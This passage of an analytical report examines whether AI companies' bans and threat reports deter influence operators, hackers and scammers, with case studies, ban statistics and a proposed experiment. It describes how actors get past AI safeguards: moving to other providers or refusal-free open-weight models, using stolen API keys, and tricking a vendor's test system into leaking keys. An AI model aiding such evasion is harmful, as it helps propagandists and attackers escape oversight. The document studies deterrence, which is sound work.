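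The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, because the user already had a plan and wanted help improving it. It may have made the campaign slightly worse, since a good language model can prevent mistakes like an awkward hashtag. But the unit's other work was not much more successful. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. An audience close to zero was normal for these operators, whatever tools they used.

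It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports described running AI models on the operators' own computers, where no foreign company could see or stop their use. One monthly report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the teams used these models regularly, and nothing ties the models to the Takaichi campaign. People may have done the planning instead, as the organisation had many operators. One report put the number in the province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

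An organisation of that size had little to lose from a refusal, because a colleague could do the work instead. In the decision rule, this means B was small. The eventual ban stopped the organisation from using OpenAI's model to edit its paperwork. It also left OpenAI less able to observe the operation, since the user would presumably write later status reports elsewhere.

Earlier exposure had not ended the activity either. In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, a sprawling Chinese influence operation, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024 OpenAI publicly linked Spamouflage to a website called revealscum[.]com. The user later claimed that "cyber special operations" teams had built a site to pressure more than 20 dissidents by publishing their personal details. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the exact words in the logo of revealscum[.]com. This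 shows that somebody inside the organisation was still presenting the site as an accomplishment after a foreign company had exposed it, though it doesn't prove that the site was still running.

OpenAI published its report on the Takaichi campaign in February 2026. The two groups of accounts that OpenAI described in June suggest that some Chinese operators kept using ChatGPT after that report, but there is no evidence that they were the people behind the Takaichi campaign.

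### Other models and other people's accounts

Moving from one company's model to another's may be the easiest form of displacement, and companies can detect it only if they share information. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. The next year, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude, and OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed public report with enabling it to recognise the same actor. The dates of the two reports do not show that the ban on ChatGPT drove the actor to Claude, because it may have been using both from the start.

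In a case in Kenya, by contrast, OpenAI privately told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier enforcement. The tip led Anthropic to an account that was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. The companies caught this repeat offender without publishing anything first. For this purpose, a confidential message worked as well as a public report, though only between companies that already talk to each other.

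Actors can also avoid AI companies' bans by running open-weight models themselves. Recorded Future, a security company, reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was generating articles with its own copies of Meta's Llama 3. The operators had chosen versions without the usual refusals and no longer had to rely on Western AI services. This clearly put their use of AI beyond any company's bans. It is less clear that they switched because of the risk of getting caught, since they may also have been motivated by cost, privacy or volume.

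Some actors have already arranged to work without a commercial model by the time a company finds them. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on the customer's premises with a local model, so the ban ended the design work but did not stop the surveillance. A weapons team in Yemen had likewise used the service to build a simulation toolkit that worked offline, so closing its account could not take the toolkit away.

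Actors can also stay with a leading model by using somebody else's account. The hacktivist mentioned earlier, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for API keys left in them by mistake. A proxy on the hacktivist's computer then switched between the stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The campaign ran this way for a month. It targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into the internal systems of at least 14.

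Another actor, GTG-50020, was a Russian-speaking extortionist who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms. The extortionist tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the keys it held for several providers. The attacks on the vendor and other targets then switched automatically to running at the vendor's expense. The extortionist used the same infrastructure to attack about 30 AI companies in about four days, and hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model but never did.

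When an AI company cancels a stolen key, it inconveniences the key's legitimate owner, and the records of the attack lead to that owner first. The thief loses only the time it takes to find another key. In the decision rule, L (the loss from a ban) and e (the chance of exposure) are therefore both very low for the thief. These cases show that banned users could switch to stolen keys, but none of these actors is known to have done so because of an earlier ban.

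Buyers can also get cheated. GTG-50021, a group speaking Russian and Ukrainian, advertised cheap access to Claude. It sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Someone who loses an account and turns to this market may pay for an inferior model and have their credentials stolen. That risk, which exists without any action by AI companies, makes resellers a less attractive alternative.

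### What moving costs the actor

For influence operations, the quality of the model seems to matter little. OpenAI tracked seven tweets that a user connected with Rybar, a large Russian propaganda network, had generated from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful had 57, on an account with 827. If followers make the difference, a propagandist who switches to a slightly weaker model loses almost nothing, and platforms can damage an operation far more by closing its large accounts than OpenAI can by closing a ChatGPT account.

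Hackers and scientists lose more when they have to use a weaker model. In another of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher outside the United States wanted help with experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which had lighter safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimated that the help was mostly clerical work, data analysis and study planning, well below what a stronger model could have given. Enforcement displaced the work rather than stopping it, but probably still reduced the danger.

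Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, made a similar switch. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This is the closest any of these cases comes to an actor stopping, although Zhipu only stopped targeting Fable and continued with other models. It is an example of deterrence by denial, because the safeguards made Fable not worth the trouble and publicity played no part.

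How much capability an actor loses by moving to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the leading ones. At the end of 2026, they were months behind. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December. Anyone could download it from early November. An actor who loses access to a leading service can therefore switch to a model roughly as capable as the best one available several months earlier, and this alternative improves with each new open-weight release.

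Developers can make an open-weight model less useful to hackers before releasing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so a hacker with the new model was still far better equipped than one with the old.

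The reduction is larger than it looks for attacks with many steps. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes five steps in a row, the model succeeds at each as often as it did on the test, and the attacker gets one try at each. The chance of completing the attack would be about 61% with the original model (0.905 to the fifth power), about 35% with the restricted model, and about 0.4% with the predecessor. Real attackers can usually try again, though, which would narrow the difference between the original and restricted models. They also need computers powerful enough to run a large model, or a rented server, which is a real cost for one person but a minor one for a government.

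As open-weight models improve, B in the decision rule shrinks, so a smaller threat of bans or publicity is enough to make the actor leave, but the actor then has a good alternative to move to. Companies could see misuse of their services decline while total misuse stayed the same. National figures on AI-assisted attacks have the same problem on a larger scale.

### The missing group

None of the actors followed here is known to have quit because of a ban or a report, but this doesn't show that no actor does. An actor who returns leaves evidence, such as a reused website, a familiar style of prompt or a payment card that investigators have seen before. An actor who quits leaves no such evidence, but neither does one who opens a new account that nobody recognises, moves to a private model or reaches the end of a contract. Influence operations also often have a natural end date. One that Anthropic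 disrupted had spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. If its author had stopped in October, the end of the election would have explained it as well as deterrence.

The repeat offenders a company detects reveal little about how many banned actors gave up. In a hypothetical case, a company bans 100 actors and 30 return. Of the other 70, perhaps 40 quit and 30 move elsewhere, or perhaps only 5 quit and 65 move elsewhere. If the company recognises half of those who return, it will record 15 repeat offenders either way and know nothing about what the other 85 did, although eight times as many actors quit in the first scenario. Its next report might also count the 15 unrecognised returners as new threats.

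The choice of cases also biases the picture toward actors who return. After a ban, investigators look for the actor's habits on new accounts, and a repeat offender makes a better story than finding nothing. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and an amateur who read about a ban, got scared and quit would be neither. Such people may well exist, particularly among those who have invested little money or commitment. They are also the people publicity would be most likely to reach before they had done anything worth investigating, in which case no company would have had an account to close.

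Better evidence that an actor had quit would be a client cancelling a contract and citing the report, or a manager telling staff in writing to stop. Several AI companies could also search their records together and find that the actor had disappeared from all their services at once. Even then, the actor might still be running an open-weight model such as Qwen on its own computers.

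## Why the published counts cannot measure deterrence

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish counts of the misuse they have stopped, but these don't include actors who quit. If enough actors quit, the companies should have fewer accounts to ban. But the counts also depend on how well the companies detect misuse, how many people use their models and which cases their staff choose to write about, so bans could easily rise even while the reports were deterring many people.

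### Accounts and networks

Anthropic's totals cover every kind of ban, not only those for hacking or propaganda. Anthropic (2025) reports 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, before the company had published any threat reports.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | General threat reports by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | None |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | March |
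| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | August and November |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | None |

Changes in Anthropic's ban counts are weak evidence that its reports either deter misuse or embolden it. Bans fell by 37% in the half-year of its first report and rose nearly eightfold in a half-year without one, which could suggest deterrence. But they also doubled in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic published two reports, which could suggest emboldening.

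The totals may not count the same thing over time. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude, as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The later totals could therefore include a student in an unsupported country who used Claude for homework.

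Anthropic (2026) gave no reason for the jump to 11.4 million bans, but its record on appeals suggests that mistakes account for some of it. The company reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals (about 3%) in the second half of 2025, and 42,000 after 398,000 appeals (about 11%) in the first half of 2026. Few banned users appeal, so the share of mistaken bans among all 11.4 million could be much higher or lower than 11%.

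OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. It had counted more than 20 by October 2024, and a year later it wrote that it had "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" since February 2024. That is roughly 20 in the first eight months and 20 in the next twelve, so the monthly pace seems to have fallen by about a third. But the total includes only networks that OpenAI wrote about, so its staff could have doubled it by writing up more cases. In February 2026, OpenAI mentioned taking down "many scam operations" over the previous year but described only a selection of them. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer total. Its reports from June to October 2026 added at least six operations, but the June report, for instance, gave no running count.

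The published counts also depend on which cases a company chooses to report. OpenAI singled out the Burke Institute campaign for its "elaborate construction", although its audiences were small. It considered the two Chinese campaigns of June significant for what they revealed about the operators' intentions, although hardly anyone had engaged with them. These are sensible reasons to publish a case, but they mean that the number of published cases doesn't reliably track the amount of misuse. If the number of routine operations halved, investigators might still find just as many unusual ones to write about.

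### How bans can rise while misuse falls

The number of bans equals the number of attempts at misuse multiplied by the share that the company detects. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a service in one year and the company catches 20% of them, so it bans 200. The next year, threat reports scare some people off and only 700 try, but better classifiers catch 40% of them, so the company bans 280. Bans rose by 40% even though attempts fell by 30%. Because the detection rate doubled, bans would have fallen only if attempts had fallen by more than half.

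Bans can also fall while misuse rises. If 1,200 people try and have learned to hide well enough that the company catches only 10%, it will ban 120 of them. Compared with the first year, bans have fallen by 40% and misuse has risen by 20%. A company that took the drop in bans as proof that its reports were working would be mistaking better evasion for deterrence.

These examples assume one account per person, but many actors use more. A scammer who has a 30% chance of losing an account each week, and replaces each one immediately, will lose about 16 accounts in a year. If the company detects more misuse and raises that chance to 60%, the scammer will lose about 31. The company's ban total has doubled because it made scamming more difficult, but the number of scammers hasn't changed.

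Growth in the number of users causes a similar problem. If publicity halves the share of users who misuse a service while the number of users triples, attempts will rise by 50% despite the deterrent effect. Companies could correct for this by publishing bans per million active users. Improvements in models are harder to correct for. Better models give people more reason to misuse the service by raising B (the gain over the next-best tool) in the decision rule, and this may outweigh whatever the threat reports add to the expected cost.

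A single company's count also misses misuse that moves to other companies' models. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that operators may use different models at different points in their work.

A company could learn more about deterrence by estimating its detection rate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An AI company could similarly compare the abusive accounts flagged by its classifiers with those reported in outside tips. If classifiers flag 200 accounts, tips identify 50, and 10 are on both lists, the classifiers caught 10 of the 50 reported accounts, or 20%. That implies about 1,000 abusive accounts in total. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but careless actors are probably more likely to end up on both, in which case the true total would be higher. Still, a rough estimate repeated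 every year would be more useful for studying deterrence than an exact count of bans.

### The 832 hacking accounts

The most detailed figures concern hackers and come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

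Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to write malware or similar tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. Guru and colleagues also scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100, adding together the threat the actor seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second.

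The sample was not designed to measure trends in misuse, so this large change does not show that hackers had read Anthropic's reports and carried on regardless. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the accounts as "just a subset" of those Anthropic had banned, chosen because the company had enough detail to analyse them. An attacker who has an AI agent work through a network for hours leaves much more detail than one who asks a few harmless-looking questions, so an attacker who learned to be careful might drop out of the sample while continuing to misuse AI.

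Changes in measurement may also explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed". The score also includes the model's contribution, so a user who made the same requests of a better model could get a higher score. The researchers still believe that behaviour changed, because more actors were asking for help with live operations inside a network. Searches for valid accounts on a compromised system increased by 8.9%, for example, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This is reasonable evidence of a change among the hackers Anthropic caught and could describe, but much weaker evidence about hackers in general.

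Even if the rise is entirely real, threat reports could still have deterred many hackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic caught 400 hackers in the first half of the study, 134 at medium risk or higher and 266 at low risk. If threat reports then led about 160 (60%) of the low-risk hackers to give up, and everyone else carried on, the share at medium risk or higher would rise to 56% in the second half, as it did in the study.

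The fall in phishing is just as ambiguous. In *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya took it as a sign that attackers had moved on to more serious uses, but also warned that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Phishers may have done the same, since a free model can write a convincing email.

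### National figures

Statistics from national agencies can cover attacks made with any company's model, including open-weight models, so they are better suited to detecting a change in total harm. But they depend on what victims notice and report.

Assessments of cyberattacks can change within weeks. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed one. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026), announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had apparently begun before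 experts could see it, although the earlier statements may have concerned a somewhat different set of attacks.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the increase. The NCSC said organisations were reporting incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for testing defences, in which AI agents carry out the attack. It called these tools noisy and therefore easy to detect. If the next versions are quieter, as the agency warned they might be, recorded attacks could fall even if no attacker has been deterred.

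The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Neither route requires an account in the attacker's own name, so the British rise is very weak evidence about whether threat reports discouraged people from misusing ChatGPT or Claude directly. Some attackers may have switched tools after a ban, and others may never have had an account with a leading AI company.

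Japan has published counts of reported data breaches through unauthorised access. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports in April, 163 in May, 185 in June, 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) compared the total of 2,094 since April with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

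The fivefold jump is unlikely to be noise, but the figures count reports rather than attacks. The Commission warned that they were preliminary and that a contractor and its client may both report the same event. The figures also leave out reports that reach the Commission through other ministries, such as those from banks and telecoms companies. Nippon.com wrote only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, so the number that did is unknown.

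Double counting could greatly inflate the totals. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that on 13 November hackers attacked KARTE, a service run by Plaid, and caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would add more reports than the Commission received in the previous six and a half months. A private survey by MM Research Institute counted only 237 breaches in all of November, far fewer than the Commission's total for half of October, presumably because the two were counting different things.

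OpenAI and Anthropic both published threat reports between August and October, while the Japanese figures were rising. This timing doesn't show that the reports encouraged the attacks, and for the same reason a company couldn't credit its reports if the figures fell next spring.

### An experiment that could measure an effect

AI companies could learn much more from an experiment on the actors they ban. They already notify many of these actors, so they could randomly vary the wording of the notice. One group would be told only that the account is closed. The other would also be told, truthfully, that the company publishes reports on misuse and shares evidence with other companies. Investigators would then track how many actors in each group returned within 90 days. They would need to randomize by actor rather than by account, because otherwise a scammer with 20 accounts could receive both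 versions, making the groups harder to compare.

The groups would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 40% of actors return after a plain notice and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 32%. It accepts the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (which gives the 1.96 below) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (which gives the 0.84). The number of actors needed in each group is

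n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ (0.40 − 0.32)² ≈ 560

That makes about 1,120 actors in total, more than the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study, though the company banned more hackers than the study covered. Detecting a fall half as large, to 36%, would take about 2,300 actors in each group. Such numbers may be realistic for scammers and ordinary cybercriminals, but not for influence operations. If OpenAI had divided its first 40 networks into two groups of 20, the experiment would probably have detected a fall in the return rate only if it dropped from 40% to about 5% or lower. Several companies could pool their cases over some years, but the models and the actors would change in the meantime.

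A more awkward problem is that if the warning makes actors hide better, the result would look like deterrence. Suppose half the actors in each group return, so the warning deters nobody. Investigators recognise 80% of the returning actors who received the plain notice, and record a return rate of 40%. Returning actors who received the warning are more careful, so investigators recognise only 64% of them and record a return rate of 32%. The experiment was designed to detect such a fall, so the company would wrongly conclude that the warning deterred people, and a larger sample would only make it more confident.

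To guard against this, investigators would have to look beyond their own service. They could check whether a banned scammer's websites and advertisements were still running, and ask other AI companies whether the same actor had appeared on their services. The people checking should not know which notice each actor had received. If the warned group disappeared from the company's records but kept as many websites running as the other group, it had probably moved or hidden. Some actors return within days, but others may wait for attention to fade, so the company should track them for more than 90 days and record when each one returns.

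Even a clear result would show only the effect of a private warning, and researchers have already tested warning messages on other online offenders. To test publication, a company would have to vary the delay between the ban and the report. It could take cases it had already decided to publish and choose at random which to publish within a week and which to hold for 90 days. During those 90 days, the actors in the second group would be like people the company had banned quietly, so it could attribute any difference in how often the two groups returned to publication. Victims and other companies should get private warnings at once in both groups, and urgent cases should stay out of the experiment.

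This version would take years to reach 560 cases per group because companies publish so few cases. It would also measure only how publication affects the actors a report describes. Actors in the delayed group could still read about the others, so the effect of a general fear of exposure would cancel out in the comparison. People who read a report and decided never to open an account would be in neither group.

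## What operators' own documents say about being exposed

Some of the paperwork that propaganda contractors produce for their clients has become public. In 2024 journalists obtained thousands of internal files from a Russian contractor, and another batch leaked in 2026. OpenAI has also read status reports that operators wrote with ChatGPT. These documents show how operators describe their work to clients, and sometimes how operators and clients react to being exposed.

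The writers wanted to impress their superiors, so their claims of success are poor evidence that they succeeded, but better evidence of what they expected their superiors to value. A contractor who passes on a foreign exposé as good news presumably expects the client to see it that way.

### The contractor behind Doppelganger

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company run by Ilya Gambashidze. It works under the direct supervision of Russia's Presidential Administration, according to Khodorkovsky's *Projects 2026*, which translates one of the company's leaked planning files. Since 2022 the company has run Doppelganger, a campaign that copies the websites of well-known news organisations and fills the copies with Russian propaganda. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the company used Meta's advertising system to spread this material. The operators also built dozens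 of their own news sites, which mixed propaganda with articles on ordinary subjects such as sport.

The files that leaked in 2024 set out the company's goals. CeMAS (2024) found that in Germany it wanted approval of the far-right party AfD to rise and approval of the Greens to fall. It also wanted Germans to feel anxious about the future and unwilling to give up their own prosperity for a "victory over Russia". The company could hardly prove it had achieved any of this, since the AfD could also gain support because of rents or immigration.

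James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia of Lund University studied more than 3,000 of the files for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), they concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that countermeasures had not worked as intended. They found that the company had instead exploited the countermeasures to strengthen its position. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who studies disinformation, made a related argument in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), that the company misled its own government about its influence and that anxious Western coverage helped it do so.

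A promotional video from the leaked files shows how this could work. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Gambashidze, wearing a military jacket with a patch that reads "Russian ideological armed forces", takes off his sunglasses to dramatic music and announces that French intelligence exposed Doppelganger. He then describes his company's work, including that of a 24-person team that monitors more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. The site thought the video was probably meant for clients such as the Interior Ministry or the State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament.

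Gambashidze may have been referring to VIGINUM, a monitoring agency that had reported on the campaign. VIGINUM is not an intelligence service, so "French intelligence" would overstate its status. The video is strong evidence that a contractor saw exposure as something to advertise, but it doesn't show that any client was impressed.

### How the client reacted

The second leak includes messages from a workplace chat server, which provide some evidence about the client. The messages probably came from the account of Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration who coordinates propaganda for foreign audiences. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes reports on two disinformation campaigns, which Zakharova shared with a contact codenamed "Edward Bernays", after the public relations pioneer. One campaign claimed that Armenia's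 prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of corruption.

The reports came from Storm-1516, a Russian group that spreads invented stories. The writers credited 17 to 19 "counterparties" with generating millions of views, and focused especially on articles debunking the stories and how far those articles had spread. They may have counted a debunk as extra publicity, since it repeats the story to new readers. But a manager might also track debunks to measure the damage they did. The first explanation is somewhat more likely because the debunks appeared in reports of "successes".

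"Edward Bernays", whom gnidaproject thinks was connected to Russian military intelligence, also sent Zakharova a Deutsche Welle article with the comment "they're writing about us". The article was about a sabotage campaign in Germany in which several people had allegedly blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars and left stickers reading "Be greener!", so that drivers would blame the Greens. The police had arrested suspects, and the article explained the deception. The comment may have been a boast, a joke or a warning.

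### What exposure earned and what it cost

The company profited from being exposed only if it used the exposure in a sales pitch, the client found it persuasive, and the client then paid more than it otherwise would have. The video is good evidence of the first step, and the messages are weak evidence of the second. For the third, none of these accounts links a contract or a budget increase to a particular exposure.

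The company's survival is only weak evidence that the exposure impressed the Presidential Administration. The company worked for a government at war with Ukraine and hostile to Ukraine's supporters, so there was demand for its services whether or not a French agency had written about it. Suppose there was a 95% chance that the Administration would keep the company if the exposure had impressed it, and an 85% chance if it had been indifferent. Someone who considered the two equally likely should, on learning that the company had kept its work, raise the probability that the Administration was impressed from 50% to only about 53%.

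The operation's setbacks are a little easier to see. EU DisinfoLab (2024) lists seven Russian individuals and five entities, including the SDA, that the European Union sanctioned over the operation in July 2023, after reports by VIGINUM and Meta. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 of the operation's web domains. Explainer's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”* reports that many of the sites went offline that month.

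A company paid by the Russian state needs a European bank account less than an exporter does, but it still has to buy domains and advertisements abroad, so sanctions probably made its work more awkward. EU DisinfoLab judged in May 2024 that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation. The operation was built to survive the loss of individual sites, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes it as running continuously from 2022 through 2026.

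The theft of the files seems to have alarmed the client more than any description of the campaign. In the second leak, gnidaproject found a list of questions from Zakharova for "Ilya" and "Nikolai", very probably Gambashidze and Nikolay Tupikin, who runs a closely linked company. She asked why Ilya had taken notes at closed meetings, how a foreign intelligence agency had got into Nikolai's network so easily, and whether the two men worked for foreign intelligence services or companies.

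One question on the list for Ilya was whether he had planned to publicise the material internationally, and for what purpose. So someone in the Presidential Administration at least considered that a contractor might want his secret work known abroad. The list presents this as a possible betrayal, which is evidence that the client did not welcome every kind of exposure. The client may have enjoyed its enemies' complaints about fake websites and still been furious that they could read its minutes.

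Even so, Gambashidze seems to have kept his position. The planning file that Khodorkovsky translated sets out the company's projects for 2026 in Europe and Armenia. Vladimir Putin reportedly endorsed the company's plan to keep Viktor Orban in power in Hungary, but the effort failed. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the company to a fake news report claiming that Zelenskyy had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. The story had millions of views before journalists debunked it. None of this suggests that the company's client had decided exposure made it useless.

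### Two views of the Doppelganger case

One interpretation is that exposure kept a mediocre operation going. Pamment and Tsurtsumia's findings support this, as does an argument by PGI, a British security consultancy, that the campaign mainly affected the companies investigating it. PGI asked why anyone would keep paying for domains, content and fake profiles after investigators had identified the companies and people responsible. It answered that the campaign was "imposing a cost on us", because every company in the field was having staff write about the same tactics and reach the same conclusions. If a client wanted to waste its opponents' time, those reports would be what it was paying for.

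The other interpretation is that exposure revealed how weak the operation was. Reports and leaks showed that the operators exaggerated, and gave platforms, governments and hosting companies the information they needed to act. Without them, people might have overestimated the campaign even more, and more readers might have mistaken the fake articles for real ones. Nobody knows how large Doppelganger would have become if investigators had not published their findings.

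These interpretations are partly compatible, because an operation can fail with its audience and still succeed with its client. They disagree mainly about whether a report of failure reaches the client and changes its mind. Gambashidze's video, as Euromaidan Press describes it, mentions that French intelligence exposed the campaign. A contractor can quote that part of a report and leave out the findings on reach. A client that reads only the contractor's summary will then learn that the French were worried, but may have to read the original to learn that hardly anybody was fooled. Publishing low engagement figures therefore makes a report less useful as an advertisement, but can't stop a contractor from using it as one.

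I would put more weight on the first interpretation when the contractor controls what its client reads, and on the second when the client has its own analysts.

### Dark Clark's reports to its superiors

In October 2026 OpenAI described two operations whose members had used ChatGPT to write internal reports. It called the Russian one Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the fake persona the operators seem to have used to run a Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny, the Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. OpenAI could therefore compare what the operators told their superior with what had happened.

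| What the operators claimed | What others could confirm |
|---|---|
| They posed as education officials in Lima, and schools held events featuring Stepan Bandera | A Peruvian outlet reported one such event |
| They got stories about the events into the Peruvian and Polish press | OpenAI found matching articles, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted |
| They ran a research centre with paid local staff | OpenAI found more than 60 articles and judged that the operators probably controlled the centre |
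| They were behind a false story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and graffiti against him | Others had already linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network |

The Peruvian case went further than most. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, so a school event about him was likely to anger people in Poland. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera, so the effect the operators had described to their superior was real.

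The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". The claims about Milei are harder to judge. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes the false story, in which Milei bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Politology grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, and Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken it over. OpenAI could not tell whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. If it was, the operators may have been reporting their own organisation's work.

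OpenAI had evidence for its Category 5 rating beyond the operators' own claims. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes fact-checks and official denials that appeared to respond to the operators' fakes. In one fake, an audio clip released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government could hardly have ignored such a rumour, but its denial also gave the operators something to show their superior.

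The Breakout Scale overlaps awkwardly with the operators' own measures of success, because a politician's public reaction raises an operation's score and operators report such reactions to their bosses as achievements. OpenAI also called the Social Research Center "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted, a description Dark Clark's operators could cite as an achievement in their next report.

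The same publication could also get the operators into trouble. A superior who reads it will learn that they claimed other people's work as their own and gave confidential reports to an American company. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had "helped get them caught". In this respect OpenAI's report is more like the theft of the SDA's files, which led to the questions about spying, than like a fact-check. There is no evidence yet of how Dark Clark's superior reacted.

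Losing the ChatGPT accounts probably mattered less. Lautman cites an investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. The investigators did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark. But if an organisation routinely pays for its staff's subscriptions, an individual operator loses very little from a ban.

### Bogus Bylines

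OpenAI judged that the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but could not identify which one. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the US-Iran conflict, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk reports that the first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month the operation was exposed.

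That averages six or seven articles a month, which a client could verify by following the links. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although follower count is a poor measure of how many people read a given article. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale because they appeared in established media. It put the operators' social media comments, which drew few likes or replies, in Category 2.

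A contractor of this type has less to gain from exposure than the SDA did, because it can already prove that it delivered what it sold, and its product depends on editors believing that its authors exist. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, took down their author pages. Posts by another persona in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, were still up when NPR reported on the case. The contractor can invent new journalists, but it will need to build their publication records, and editors who read about the case may check more carefully.

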